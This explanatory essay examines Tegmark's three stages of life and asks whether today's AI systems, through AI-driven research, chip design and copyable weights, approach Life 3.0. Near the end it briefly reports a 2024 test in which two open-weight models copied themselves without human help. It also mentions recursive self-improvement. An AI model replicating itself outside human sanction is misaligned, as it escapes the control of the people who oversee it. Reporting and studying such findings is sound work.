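# Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0: Max Tegmark's three stages of life as a way of thinking about AI

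## The three stages and where the idea comes from

The physicist Max Tegmark divides the development of life into three stages, which he calls Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He introduced the stages in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future of life. The stages differ in how far a form of life can design itself. Bacteria, which are Life 1.0, design neither their bodies nor their behaviour. Humans, who are Life 2.0, can't redesign the bodies that evolution gave them, but they decide much of what they learn. Life 3.0 would design both its body and its behaviour. No such life exists yet, but Tegmark thinks that AI may bring it about.

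### Life, hardware and software

Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". He explains why in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a Scientific American extract from the book. Some rival definitions require life to consist of cells, which might rule out both future intelligent machines and civilisations on other planets. Tegmark did not want to limit the discussion to the species that people have met so far. His definition is contested, but under it a machine that retains its complexity and copies itself counts as alive, whatever it is made of.

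On this view, a living thing copies information. A bacterium duplicates its DNA by putting existing atoms into the same arrangement as the original, and that arrangement is the information it passes to the next generation.

Tegmark then borrows the terms "hardware" and "software" from computing. Hardware is the physical structure of a living thing or machine, such as a body, a brain or a chip. Software is the algorithms and knowledge that the living thing or machine uses to process information and decide what to do. Even a bacterium has both. The hardware of many bacteria includes a sensor for sugar in the surrounding liquid and flagella, which work like propellers. Their software can be a very simple rule: if the sugar reading is lower than it was a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella to change direction.

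A bacterium's DNA contains this rule from the start, just as it contains the plan for the flagella, so the bacterium never has to learn it. Over many generations, random mutations altered both, and natural selection kept the changes that helped bacteria find sugar. This is what Tegmark means by evolving. His main example of designing is a person who decides to learn French instead of Spanish, which he describes as installing one software module in the brain rather than another. Parents and teachers make most such choices for a young child, who gradually takes over.

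When we talk about software in a brain, we assume that we can describe a computation without describing the material that carries it out. Tegmark defends this assumption, which he calls substrate independence, meaning that the same computation can run on different physical materials. He compares computation to waves. A physicist can work out how a sound fades with distance or bounces off a wall without knowing what air is made of, because the only property of the air in the wave equation is the speed of the wave. If computation is like this, software that now runs on neurons could in principle run on something else.

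### The stages

The ability to design its own software lets a living thing adapt faster. Bacteria that are often exposed to antibiotics may evolve resistance over many generations, but no individual bacterium learns to avoid the drug. A girl who learns she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once. Tegmark sees an even larger advantage for whole populations, because speech lets useful knowledge pass from one brain to another and outlive the person who first had it, and writing lets people store more than anyone could memorise. Human DNA has changed little in 50,000 years, while the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously.

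| Stage | Tegmark's wording | His example | His date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (biological stage) | "evolves its hardware and software" | Bacteria | About 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 (cultural stage) | "evolves its hardware, designs much of its software" | Humans | About 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 (technological stage) | "designs its hardware and software" | None yet | Perhaps within the coming century |

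The last date is a forecast that Tegmark attributes to "many researchers" in Scientific American and to "many AI researchers" in *The Third Stage Of Life?*, the version of the same extract carried by the radio programme Science Friday.

Tegmark also changes his wording about who designs Life 2.0's software, and this change matters. He first describes Life 2.0 as life whose software "is largely designed", which leaves open who designs it. In his summary, Life 2.0 itself "designs much of its software". A pupil whose teachers choose every lesson fits the first description better than the second. Tegmark presents the whole scheme as being about life's ability to design itself, so the second wording is the better guide to what he means.

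Tegmark admits that the boundaries are fuzzy and uses decimals for cases in between. Mice might count as Life 1.1, because they learn many things but have no language, so most of what they learn is lost when they die. People today might count as Life 2.1, because they can fit themselves with artificial teeth and knees and pacemakers. They still cannot make themselves ten times taller or give themselves brains a thousand times bigger, which is the scale of hardware change Tegmark has in mind for Life 3.0.

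Tegmark's reason for looking to AI involves recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves AI design and the improved system does the next round. This process could drive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence, where intelligence means the ability to accomplish complex goals. The explosion might end in superintelligence, which is intelligence far above the human level across most tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend.

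### The storage argument

Tegmark supports the step from Life 1.0 to Life 2.0 by comparing how much information the brain and DNA can store. The synapses of a human brain, which are the connections between its neurons, can store about 100 terabytes. That is about 100,000 times as much as human DNA, which stores about one gigabyte. Most of what an adult knows therefore cannot come from the genes and has to enter the brain after birth.

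The extract gives no source for either figure, but both are easy to reconstruct. In *Life in the Universe*, a lecture that his website dates to 1996, the physicist Stephen Hawking put the length of human DNA at about three billion letters. DNA has four letters, so each one carries two bits, and three billion of them come to six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the number of connections in the brain at a hundred trillion, which makes 100 terabytes at one byte per connection. The byte is an assumption, but even at one bit per connection the total is 12.5 terabytes, more than ten thousand times what the DNA can hold.

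A short genetic recipe can wire a large brain, just as a few lines of code can draw an intricate pattern. But wiring that follows from the recipe alone contains no more information than the recipe does. Any further information in the wiring has to come from experience or chance.

So the argument works for most of what a brain can store, but less well for any single skill. Tegmark concludes that no infant could be born speaking perfect English, because the information would not fit into her DNA. But Hawking estimated that a paperback novel contains two million bits, and at that rate a gigabyte could hold 4,000 novels. A dictionary and a grammar would fit easily, though the genome also has to hold the instructions for building a body. Lack of storage is probably not the main reason babies are not born speaking English.

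The arithmetic also doesn't show that anyone designed the software. Children learn to walk and pick up an accent without choosing to, and mice also acquire software after birth, yet Tegmark rates them only 1.1. In a comment under a 2017 blog post about the scheme, the writer Andy West made a related objection, arguing that for most of human history, most human software has evolved. People contribute intelligent ideas in billions of small packets, and selection decides which of them last. In his view, systems designed as a whole, such as Marxism, are recent and tend to go badly. If West is right, "designs much of its software" fits a modern university better than the humans of 100,000 years ago, with whom Tegmark begins the stage.

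### Earlier schemes

Other writers had divided the history of life into stages long before 2017, and some had ended the series with self-design. Hawking's lecture comes closest to Tegmark's scheme. He defined life as an ordered system that can sustain itself against disorder and reproduce, and he counted computer viruses as alive. He described three phases. In the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, life changed through mutation and selection. The past ten thousand years have been a phase of "external transmission", in which DNA has hardly changed but the record in books has grown enormously. Hawking expected people to begin the next phase, "self designed evolution", by rewriting their own DNA. He also said that machines able to mine material and build more machines would be a new form of life that could design itself.

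Even the factor of 100,000 appears in the lecture, but Hawking used it for a different comparison, between the ten trillion bits in a national library and the hundred million bits he thought useful in human genes. His middle phase also differs from Life 2.0. It is defined by information stored outside the body, so it starts with written records instead of the first humans. Two physicists who think of life as information and ask what comes next could easily arrive at the same three steps, so these similarities are not evidence that Tegmark took the idea from Hawking.

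Kurzweil describes six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which "the universe wakes up". Evolution creates each new epoch using the information-processing methods of the previous one. Tegmark also writes of the universe waking up, but Kurzweil sorts his epochs mainly by where information is stored, first in atoms, then in DNA, neural patterns, and hardware and software designs. Kurzweil gives brains their own epoch, while Tegmark has to fit every animal that learns somewhere between 1.0 and 2.0.

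The philosopher Daniel Dennett paid much closer attention than Tegmark to the animals between bacteria and humans. In two books from the mid-1990s, he proposed what he called the Tower of Generate and Test. Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes its four floors, from the bottom up, in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error within a lifetime. Popperian creatures can test actions in their heads and discard the bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what others have discovered. Bacteria, as Tegmark describes them, belong on the bottom floor and humans on the top, but his scheme has no whole-numbered stage for the two floors in between.

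Dennett did not take his tower too literally. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he called its four creatures "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds", though he held that they mark innovations that had to evolve one way or another. In 2007, ten years before Tegmark's book, the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed adding a floor for machines. His blog post, *walterian creatures*, named these artificial creatures after the robot builder W. Grey Walter.

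Biologists tend to distrust rankings of this kind, because evolution branches and does not progress towards a goal. Godfrey-Smith takes this worry seriously but argues that abilities can still form a sequence if the later ones appear only on branches that already have the earlier ones. Learning seems to fit this pattern. In the survey he uses, every animal that can learn from the results of its own actions can also learn to associate two events, while some animals can do only the second, even though learning from results probably evolved several times. Tegmark's stages plausibly fit too, since it is hard to see how anything could redesign its hardware without first building up a great deal of knowledge. That would mean the stages come in a fixed order, but it gives no reason to expect that life will reach the last one.

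The most respected scheme in biology is the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in 1995. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised their list, which now runs from the first protocells through the genetic code, complex cells, plastids (the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts), multicellular bodies and insect-style societies to human societies with language. Two kinds of change recur: information is stored or passed on in a new form, and units that used to reproduce separately combine into a larger one, as single cells did when they formed bodies. Only the last entry resembles one of Tegmark's boundaries, and the list does not include self-design. Biologists have since asked whether AI could lead to a further transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality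 between humans and AI*, argues that it could, if children inherited copies of their parents' AI devices and selection began to act on person and device together. That transition would merge two kinds of thing, whereas in Life 3.0 one kind redesigns itself.

Szathmáry remarks that anyone can draw up a list, but what matters is how its items belong together. Tegmark's list does rather well by that standard, because all three stages come from a single question, while the major transitions need two.

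Tim Tyler, a blogger who writes about cultural evolution, was much less impressed. Tyler (2011), in *Tower of optimisation*, had already extended Dennett's tower to every process that searches for better solutions. Tyler's version has eleven floors, beginning with random search and passing through reproduction, learning, simulation and culture. Near the top, agents genetically engineer their own germ line, and on the last floor they are engineered throughout. When Tyler read the extract in Scientific American, he recognised Tegmark's stages as three of these floors. Tyler (2017), in *Max Tegmark's evolutionary classification scheme*, complained that Tegmark cited no earlier work, despite an existing literature on the major transitions, and that numbering the stages was premature and looked pseudoscientific.

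The complaint about citations is a fair criticism of the article, but Tyler was not responding to the book, and magazines often drop the notes from extracts. The Science Friday version has an asterisk after the remark that life grew more complex, but the Scientific American version does not. In the comments, Tyler also granted that it is reasonable to classify living systems by how much intelligent design went into them, which is roughly what his own tower does, though he still called "Life 3.0" a marketing gimmick.

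His objection to the numbers is harder to dismiss. Tyler had named his floors so that he could add or remove some later, and Szathmáry's revision, which shortened parts of the original list, shows that such schemes change. Tegmark's decimals help a little, since 1.1 leaves room for 1.2, but he gives no rule for what a tenth of a stage measures.

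## How to decide which stage an organism belongs to

Tegmark explains his stages through examples and gives no procedure for placing a new case. His definitions suggest one, though, with four questions:

1. Does the thing count as life?
2. What in it is hardware and what is software?
3. What shaped each part: evolution, teachers or the thing itself?
4. Are we judging an individual, a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) or a society?

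The answer to the third question determines the stage. The fourth question matters because the answer to the third can differ between a single bacterium and a thousand generations of bacteria.

| | Bacterium | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Sugar sensor, flagella | Body and brain | Body and brain |
| Software | The rule that links sensor to flagella | Instincts and memories | Instincts, skills and knowledge |
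| What shaped the hardware? | Evolution | Evolution | Evolution, with small medical additions |
| What shaped the software? | Evolution | Evolution and experience | Evolution, experience, teachers and the person's own choices |
| Unit | Cell or lineage | Individual | Individual or society |
| Stage | 1.0 | 1.1, or 2.0 if learning is enough | 2.0 or 2.1 |

Critics and biologists have found reasons to doubt several of these classifications, even though the examples are Tegmark's own.

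### Does it count as life?

Tegmark's definition requires life to replicate as well as process information. A bacterium qualifies because it copies its DNA and divides. An electronic thermostat processes information but does not make more thermostats, so it does not qualify. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review of Tegmark's book for Physics Today, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) objected that it may not be obvious how a bacterium meets the definition, while a thermostat clearly processes information and so should count as alive. His objection is hard to understand because he mentions replication in his own paraphrase of the definition.

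The replication condition is harder to apply to mules, which are nearly always sterile but clearly alive. We could answer that a mule's cells replicate, or that it belongs to a population of horses and donkeys that does, but both answers apply the condition to something other than the individual mule.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), the engineer Ali Hossaini raises a more serious objection to defining life by information. He notes that viruses and bacteria both carry genetic information and can infect other organisms. But a virus outside a cell is inert, while a bacterium takes in energy and uses it to maintain itself and reproduce. Hossaini says this is why only the bacterium counts as alive. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, he defines a living agent as a system that produces the compounds its metabolism needs, captures energy and can reproduce.

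Hossaini's reason comes from thermodynamics. Every physical system, including a strand of DNA on its own, tends to run down. Information cannot prevent this by itself, so some physical structure has to capture energy and make repairs. He therefore rejects the popular comparison of DNA to software that runs the body's hardware, because software does not physically maintain the computer.

Tegmark could accept most of this. An organism that stops taking in energy soon loses its complexity, so his definition already requires some kind of maintenance, though it doesn't specify who has to do it. A virus relies on its host for energy and machinery, so it plausibly meets Tegmark's definition but not Hossaini's. Bacteria, mice and humans meet both. The choice of definition makes little difference for most organisms, but it could matter a lot for machines, since people supply their electricity and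 spare parts.

### What is hardware and what is software?

Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, objected to the distinction between hardware and software, on which all three stages depend. He pointed out that a complete separation of the two is a feature of today's computers, and he accused Tegmark of treating the brain as if it had the same architecture. A laptop's circuits stay the same when one program replaces another, but learning physically changes the brain's synapses. In 2009, Tonghui Xu and colleagues reported that when they trained mice to reach for seeds, new spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses form, appeared on neurons in the motor cortex within an hour. Tegmark's storage argument depends on the same biology, since he places a person's knowledge in the synapses.

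Tegmark can't mean that every physical change in the brain is a change of hardware. If he did, a girl who decided to learn French would be redesigning her hardware as well as her software, and she would already be Life 3.0.

Tegmark can reply that the split between hardware and software is functional and doesn't need to be physical. In a 2017 Science Friday radio interview, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, he described hardware as made of atoms and software as made of bits that encode skills and knowledge. Bits always need some arrangement of atoms to hold them. Saving a file physically changes a laptop's disk, but we still call the file software because the same disk could have held a different one. Similarly, the girl could have learned Spanish instead with the same kinds of neurons and much the same anatomy.

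This reply is good enough for sorting organisms. It does not show that anyone could copy French from one brain to another the way people copy programs between computers, and Impett's warning still applies on that point.

The functional split between hardware and software is also unclear when experience helps build the organ itself. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for the first few months of life. When they opened it, the kittens were almost blind in that eye, because the brain had not developed the connections to use it. Normal sight could count as hardware that needs experience to grow, or as software that kittens acquire very early. Bacteria raise a different problem. Their sugar rule is just a chain of proteins that carries signals from the sensors to the flagella, so the rule and the machinery are two descriptions of the same molecules.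 This does not affect which stage bacteria belong to, because evolution shaped both the rule and the machinery.

### Can bacteria learn?

In the same interview, Tegmark said that bacteria can't learn anything during their lifetime. But they do have a memory. Antikythera's *Survival* recounts that in the 1970s the biophysicist Howard Berg and his colleagues showed that bacteria reach food by tumbling less often when its concentration is rising and more often when it is falling. A bacterium is too small to measure a difference in concentration between its two ends, so it has to compare the current concentration with an earlier one.

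*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2015) explains how the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses a short memory to move toward attractive chemicals. The cell swims smoothly for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second. If its sensors detect a rising level of an attractive chemical while it swims, it delays the next tumble. The memory consists of chemical tags (methyl groups) that enzymes add to or remove from the sensors. Because the tags change with a delay, they reflect conditions from a few seconds earlier.

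This memory is a weak objection to Tegmark, because his own version of the sugar rule compares the current reading with one from a couple of seconds earlier. The tags change constantly, but the rule for using them stays the same. Evolution can alter the rule, as laboratory work suggests. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) reports that bacteria missing parts of this system regained some of its function by evolving.

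CRISPR is a harder case. It began as an immune system in bacteria, though it is now famous as a gene-editing tool. When a virus infects a cell, the cell can insert a fragment of the virus's DNA into its own genome. It then makes RNA copies of the fragment, which guide enzymes to destroy matching DNA if the virus returns. *CRISPR-mediated phage resistance and the ghost of coevolution past* (2010) reviews the experiments that established this. In these experiments, cells that acquired a fragment became resistant to viruses carrying the same sequence and lost the resistance when researchers removed the fragment.

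So a single cell can acquire information about its surroundings and respond differently next time. *Co-evolution within structured bacterial communities results in multiple expansion of CRISPR loci* (2020) compares the process to immunisation. The cell always adds new fragments of invading DNA at the same end of its CRISPR array, so their order records past infections. Tegmark ranks mice low partly because most of what they learn dies with them. A bacterium with CRISPR does better than a mouse by that criterion, because its descendants inherit the fragments.

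It still hardly counts as Life 2.0, because the cell does not choose what to store. Cells also rarely acquire new fragments, so for a population the process looks a lot like ordinary natural selection, in which a few cells happen to gain protection, survive and multiply. *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* (2024) followed bacteria through a 30-day experiment. Whether CRISPR immunity lasted depended on how much virus the researchers added at the start and how often they added more. Where it faded, bacteria with mutations affecting their pili took over. Pili are hairlike structures on the cell surface that many viruses use to enter the cell, so in this case a change in evolved hardware replaced software the cells had acquired.

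Saying that bacteria "cannot learn" is too strong, because an individual cell learns a little, in a loose sense, and the memory persists in its lineage. Life 1.0 is still the right stage for both the cell and the lineage, since neither designs anything.

### Is culture designed?

Some animals pass on what they learn without language. In 2015, Lucy Aplin and colleagues reported an experiment with wild great tits near Oxford. They trained two birds from each of several groups to open a puzzle box by sliding its door either left or right. The trained birds' method spread to about three quarters of the birds in a typical group, and the local preference lasted into the next winter, although many of the original birds had gone. Even mice learn from each other a little. A mouse that smells a food on another mouse's breath will later tend to prefer that food. Tegmark is probably right that what mice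 learn "largely gets lost", but their lack of language is not enough to explain it, because great tits also lack language and still pass on what they learn.

In humans, culture has also changed the hardware. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Once people began to keep dairy animals, mutations that keep the enzyme active in adults became common in several populations. Europeans and East African herders have different mutations with the same effect, which suggests that selection favoured the trait separately in each place. The trait spread by selection over thousands of years and nobody designed it, so it is compatible with the statement that human hardware evolves. But it counts against Tegmark's remark in Scientific American that cultural change has made biological evolution "almost irrelevant", because keeping dairy animals led selection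 to favour these mutations.

It is harder to decide whether people design the culture itself. Good evidence supports Andy West's objection that most human software evolved. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Someone who skipped most of these steps might notice nothing wrong, because the poisoning is slow. People copy the recipe from their elders and generally can't explain why it works. Henrich concludes that selection among customs produced a method that no individual worked out.

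A person who chooses to learn Spanish is installing a software module that millions of speakers shaped without a plan. People do design some software from the start, such as legal codes and programming languages, but this is a small and mostly recent part of what anyone knows.

West seems to be right about societies, but Tegmark's description still fits an individual adult, who can decide to take up law, chess or Spanish. That is enough for Life 2.0, though it means "designs" has a weak sense at that stage. Choosing a language course is much less than engineering a new brain, which is what Tegmark means by designing hardware in Life 3.0.

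### Design or learning?

The 2017 extract uses design as the test, but in interviews and talks Tegmark often mentions only learning. In his 2018 TED talk, according to Amara's captions, he calls humans Life 2.0 "because we can learn", and he gave the same reason in *Life 3.0*, an episode of the podcast Ask A Biologist. By 2023 he seems to have extended Life 2.0 to animals with brains that can learn during their lifetime, according to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, an automatic summary of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, but a test based on learning would include those animals anyway.

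If learning is enough, mice and great tits move up from about 1.1 to 2.0, and so do many insects. More than a century ago, Karl von Frisch trained honeybees to visit cards of a particular colour by rewarding them with sugar water. His result contradicts Fourmilab's (2018) review of the book, which put everything from bacteria through insects in Life 1.0 on the grounds that only mutation and natural selection can alter their behaviour.

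Researchers can test whether an animal learns. It is much harder to find out whether it decided what to learn, and human toddlers mostly don't decide this. But learning does not fit Tegmark's date for Life 2.0. He starts the stage about 100,000 years ago, and animals were learning hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared. His explanation of human dominance also depends on speech and writing, which mice and bees lack. Design is therefore the better test for the scheme as he presents it, as long as we judge a species by what its adults can do.

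### Are humans still 2.1?

Tegmark rates humans 2.1 because we can replace some parts of our bodies, and in interviews he also mentions cochlear implants. Keating agreed that humans are "at best" 2.1, since we can't yet copy or improve ourselves at will, but he wondered whether the decimals mean much and asked if Life 3.1 would differ from Life 3.1415.

Gene editing is a better test than a knee replacement, because it changes the instructions for the body. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease. Doctors take blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them with CRISPR so that they produce a fetal form of haemoglobin, and put them back. In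 2025 a team in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a therapy it had developed in about six months to correct one faulty letter in his DNA.

These changes are new in kind but still small. Each targets a single gene or a short stretch of DNA, and the two treatments relieve a disease without giving patients abilities that healthy people lack. Patients' children don't inherit the changes, because the treatments edit blood or liver cells. He Jiankui's experiment came closer to redesigning a lineage, since the twins could pass the edits on. None of these changes comes close to giving someone a brain a thousand times bigger, so Life 2.1 still looks about right for humans.

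The grade also depends on whether it describes an individual or a society. KJ, who was a baby, and the patients who receive Casgevy did not design their treatments. Large teams developed them, relying on decades of other people's research, including research on how bacteria fight viruses. So it is a society that redesigns human hardware. A society can arguably pass the first question too, since it keeps its complexity as members come and go and sometimes founds new societies. An adult who chooses to study Spanish is Life 2.0 as an individual, and the extra tenth in "Life 2.1" belongs to the society that makes pacemakers and edits genes.

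## Which stage today's AI systems have reached

The four questions are harder to answer for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, than for a mouse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from 2026, are examples. The hardware of such a model is the chips it runs on. Its software is mainly its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, plus the ordinary code that runs them. Biological evolution produced neither the chips nor the weights. If "designed" only means "not produced by biological evolution", the model already looks a lot like Life 3.0.

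### Designed by whom?

Tegmark's wording leaves some room for this conclusion. In Scientific American he describes Life 1.0 as life whose hardware and software "have evolved rather than being designed", without saying who the designer must be. But if any designer counts, the computer viruses of the 1980s were also Life 3.0, because they copied themselves and people had designed both their code and the computers they ran on.

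Tegmark told the Ask A Biologist podcast that Life 3.0 does not exist yet. In the same answer he described it as designing "its own hardware" as well as its own software. To reach that stage, a model would have to do the designing itself, and so far most of the designers are people.

The weights are a special case, because nobody designs them directly. Developers start with random numbers and adjust them by a method called gradient descent. The training program gives the model a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and a formula measures the error. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and changes the weight accordingly:

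new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Developers train the model on more text until its predictions stop improving much. In later rounds, they reward it for completing tasks such as fixing a bug.

Training resembles evolution in that nobody chooses the individual weights and the result can surprise the people who built it. But gradient descent calculates each change instead of relying on random mutations, and it doesn't need a population of competing variants. Learning is a closer comparison, and Tegmark describes machine learning as a machine's ability to "learn and improve itself from data".

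Still, developers, not the model, choose the data and the measure of success, much as parents and teachers set a small child's whole curriculum. If Life 2.0 requires a system to design its own software and not just learn, ordinary training does not bring a model to that stage. A stronger case would need AI to do the work that developers do.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI now does a lot of this work. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes how coding agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps) are speeding up the company's own research. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13%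 to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

These figures cover the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People also set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

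*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the judgement involved in research from the coding. It set eight research problems for AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coder did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. A model's score compares its use of computing time with that of the best expert on each problem. For example, a model scores 2 if it needs ten hours to match what that expert achieved in twenty.

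Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The scores of the best models have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. The recent acceleration therefore comes more from models reaching good results efficiently than from the results getting better.

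High scores did not require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component new to the literature. In the higher-scoring runs, most submissions combined published methods. A check of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of runs also found no inventions. But the human submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

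The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the expert first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about 1.7, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

A model that beats experts on TasteVal could still fail many of the tasks at OpenAI, because OpenAI counted whole tasks from everyday work, including the coding, while TasteVal gave the coding to a separate AI and scored only how well the model chose experiments and interpreted the results. In both studies, someone else had already decided what needed doing. The studies suggest that AI can do much of the work of research once a person has defined the problem and the measure of success, but they give little evidence that it can find a new approach.

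Access to the scoring function seems to matter a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of their problems, the scores of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is closer to what Tegmark means by designing one's own software. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested a modest version of this choice by asking six models to propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But Kanke could not show that the proposal a model ranked highest was any better than the one it wrote down first.

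AI does appear to speed up a laboratory as a whole. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

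Even an AI that did all of this research would be redesigning its successors more than itself, because improvements to the training code benefit a later model with different weights. The AI would be more like a parent planning a child's education than a girl choosing to learn French. An agent can change its own software in small ways, such as by writing notes or scripts that it uses later in a task. But most self-design in AI happens across successive models, and people still decide the direction of their development.

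### Can AI design its own chips?

To make a chip, engineers choose an architecture, write code that describes the circuits, and turn the code into a physical layout, which a factory uses to manufacture the chip. AI first helped with single steps of this process. Google's AlphaChip, which its researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, arranges the large blocks of a chip. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, though some chip-design researchers dispute that it beats older methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that varies programs and keeps the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the simplified circuit into a forthcoming chip.

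The newest first-hand account, OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), describes the design of Jalapeño, the company's first chip of its own. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the design in early 2025. The models' proposals shrank the circuitry of the chip's two main computing units by about 13% and 10%, and tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the savings. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

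OpenAI's models have also improved another company's design, rewriting circuit code for a flagship graphics processor from the chipmaker AMD. The changes improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that this was about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has already included some of the changes in designs it sent for manufacture.

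All of these are improvements to parts of a chip that people had planned. An agent has also designed a whole processor, though a simple one. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes Design Conductor, a system that directs language models through a long task. Engineers gave it a 219-word specification, and in 12 hours it produced the kind of layout file that chip factories use. In simulation, the processor was about as fast as an entry-level Intel chip from 2011. Nobody had manufactured the processor when TechSpot wrote about it.

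Making a chip for running frontier models takes many more people. OpenAI credits AI with helping its team take its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tapeout, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. But Verdict reports that Broadcom provided the chip implementation, networking and manufacturing, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. People also decided what the chip was for, and they build and run the factories. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that Jalapeño is not designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers.

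For hardware, Tegmark's definition of Life 3.0 requires only design, so a model could in principle qualify without running a factory. Today's models still fall short because they contribute circuits to a project that people direct. As with software, their work also benefits their successors rather than themselves. GPT-4o worked on the Jalapeño chip in 2025, but OpenAI is preparing the chip to run newer models.

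### Does a copied model count as replication?

AI models differ most from animals in how they can be copied. A person who learns French can't pass it on through her DNA, and by Tegmark's storage argument, most of what she knows would not fit there anyway. A model's weights are a file, and a copy starts with everything the original learned in training. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is 500 times Tegmark's figure for human DNA, but it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

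A file on a drive does nothing, though, much like a virus outside a cell. To run, the copy needs chips and electricity. A single Jalapeño chip is rated at 700 watts, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). People supply the power, replace failed parts and normally decide when to make a copy. But in 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves without human help in a test environment.

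Whether this makes a model alive depends on how much outside help the definition of life allows. Tegmark does not require life to replicate unaided, so a running model plausibly passes his test, as a virus does. It fails Hossaini's test because it neither captures its own energy nor maintains its own hardware.

A laboratory, taken as a system of people and models, comes closer to Life 3.0 than a model alone. It keeps its complexity as staff leave and new models replace old ones, and it sometimes produces another laboratory, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. It also designs its models' software and a growing share of its chips.

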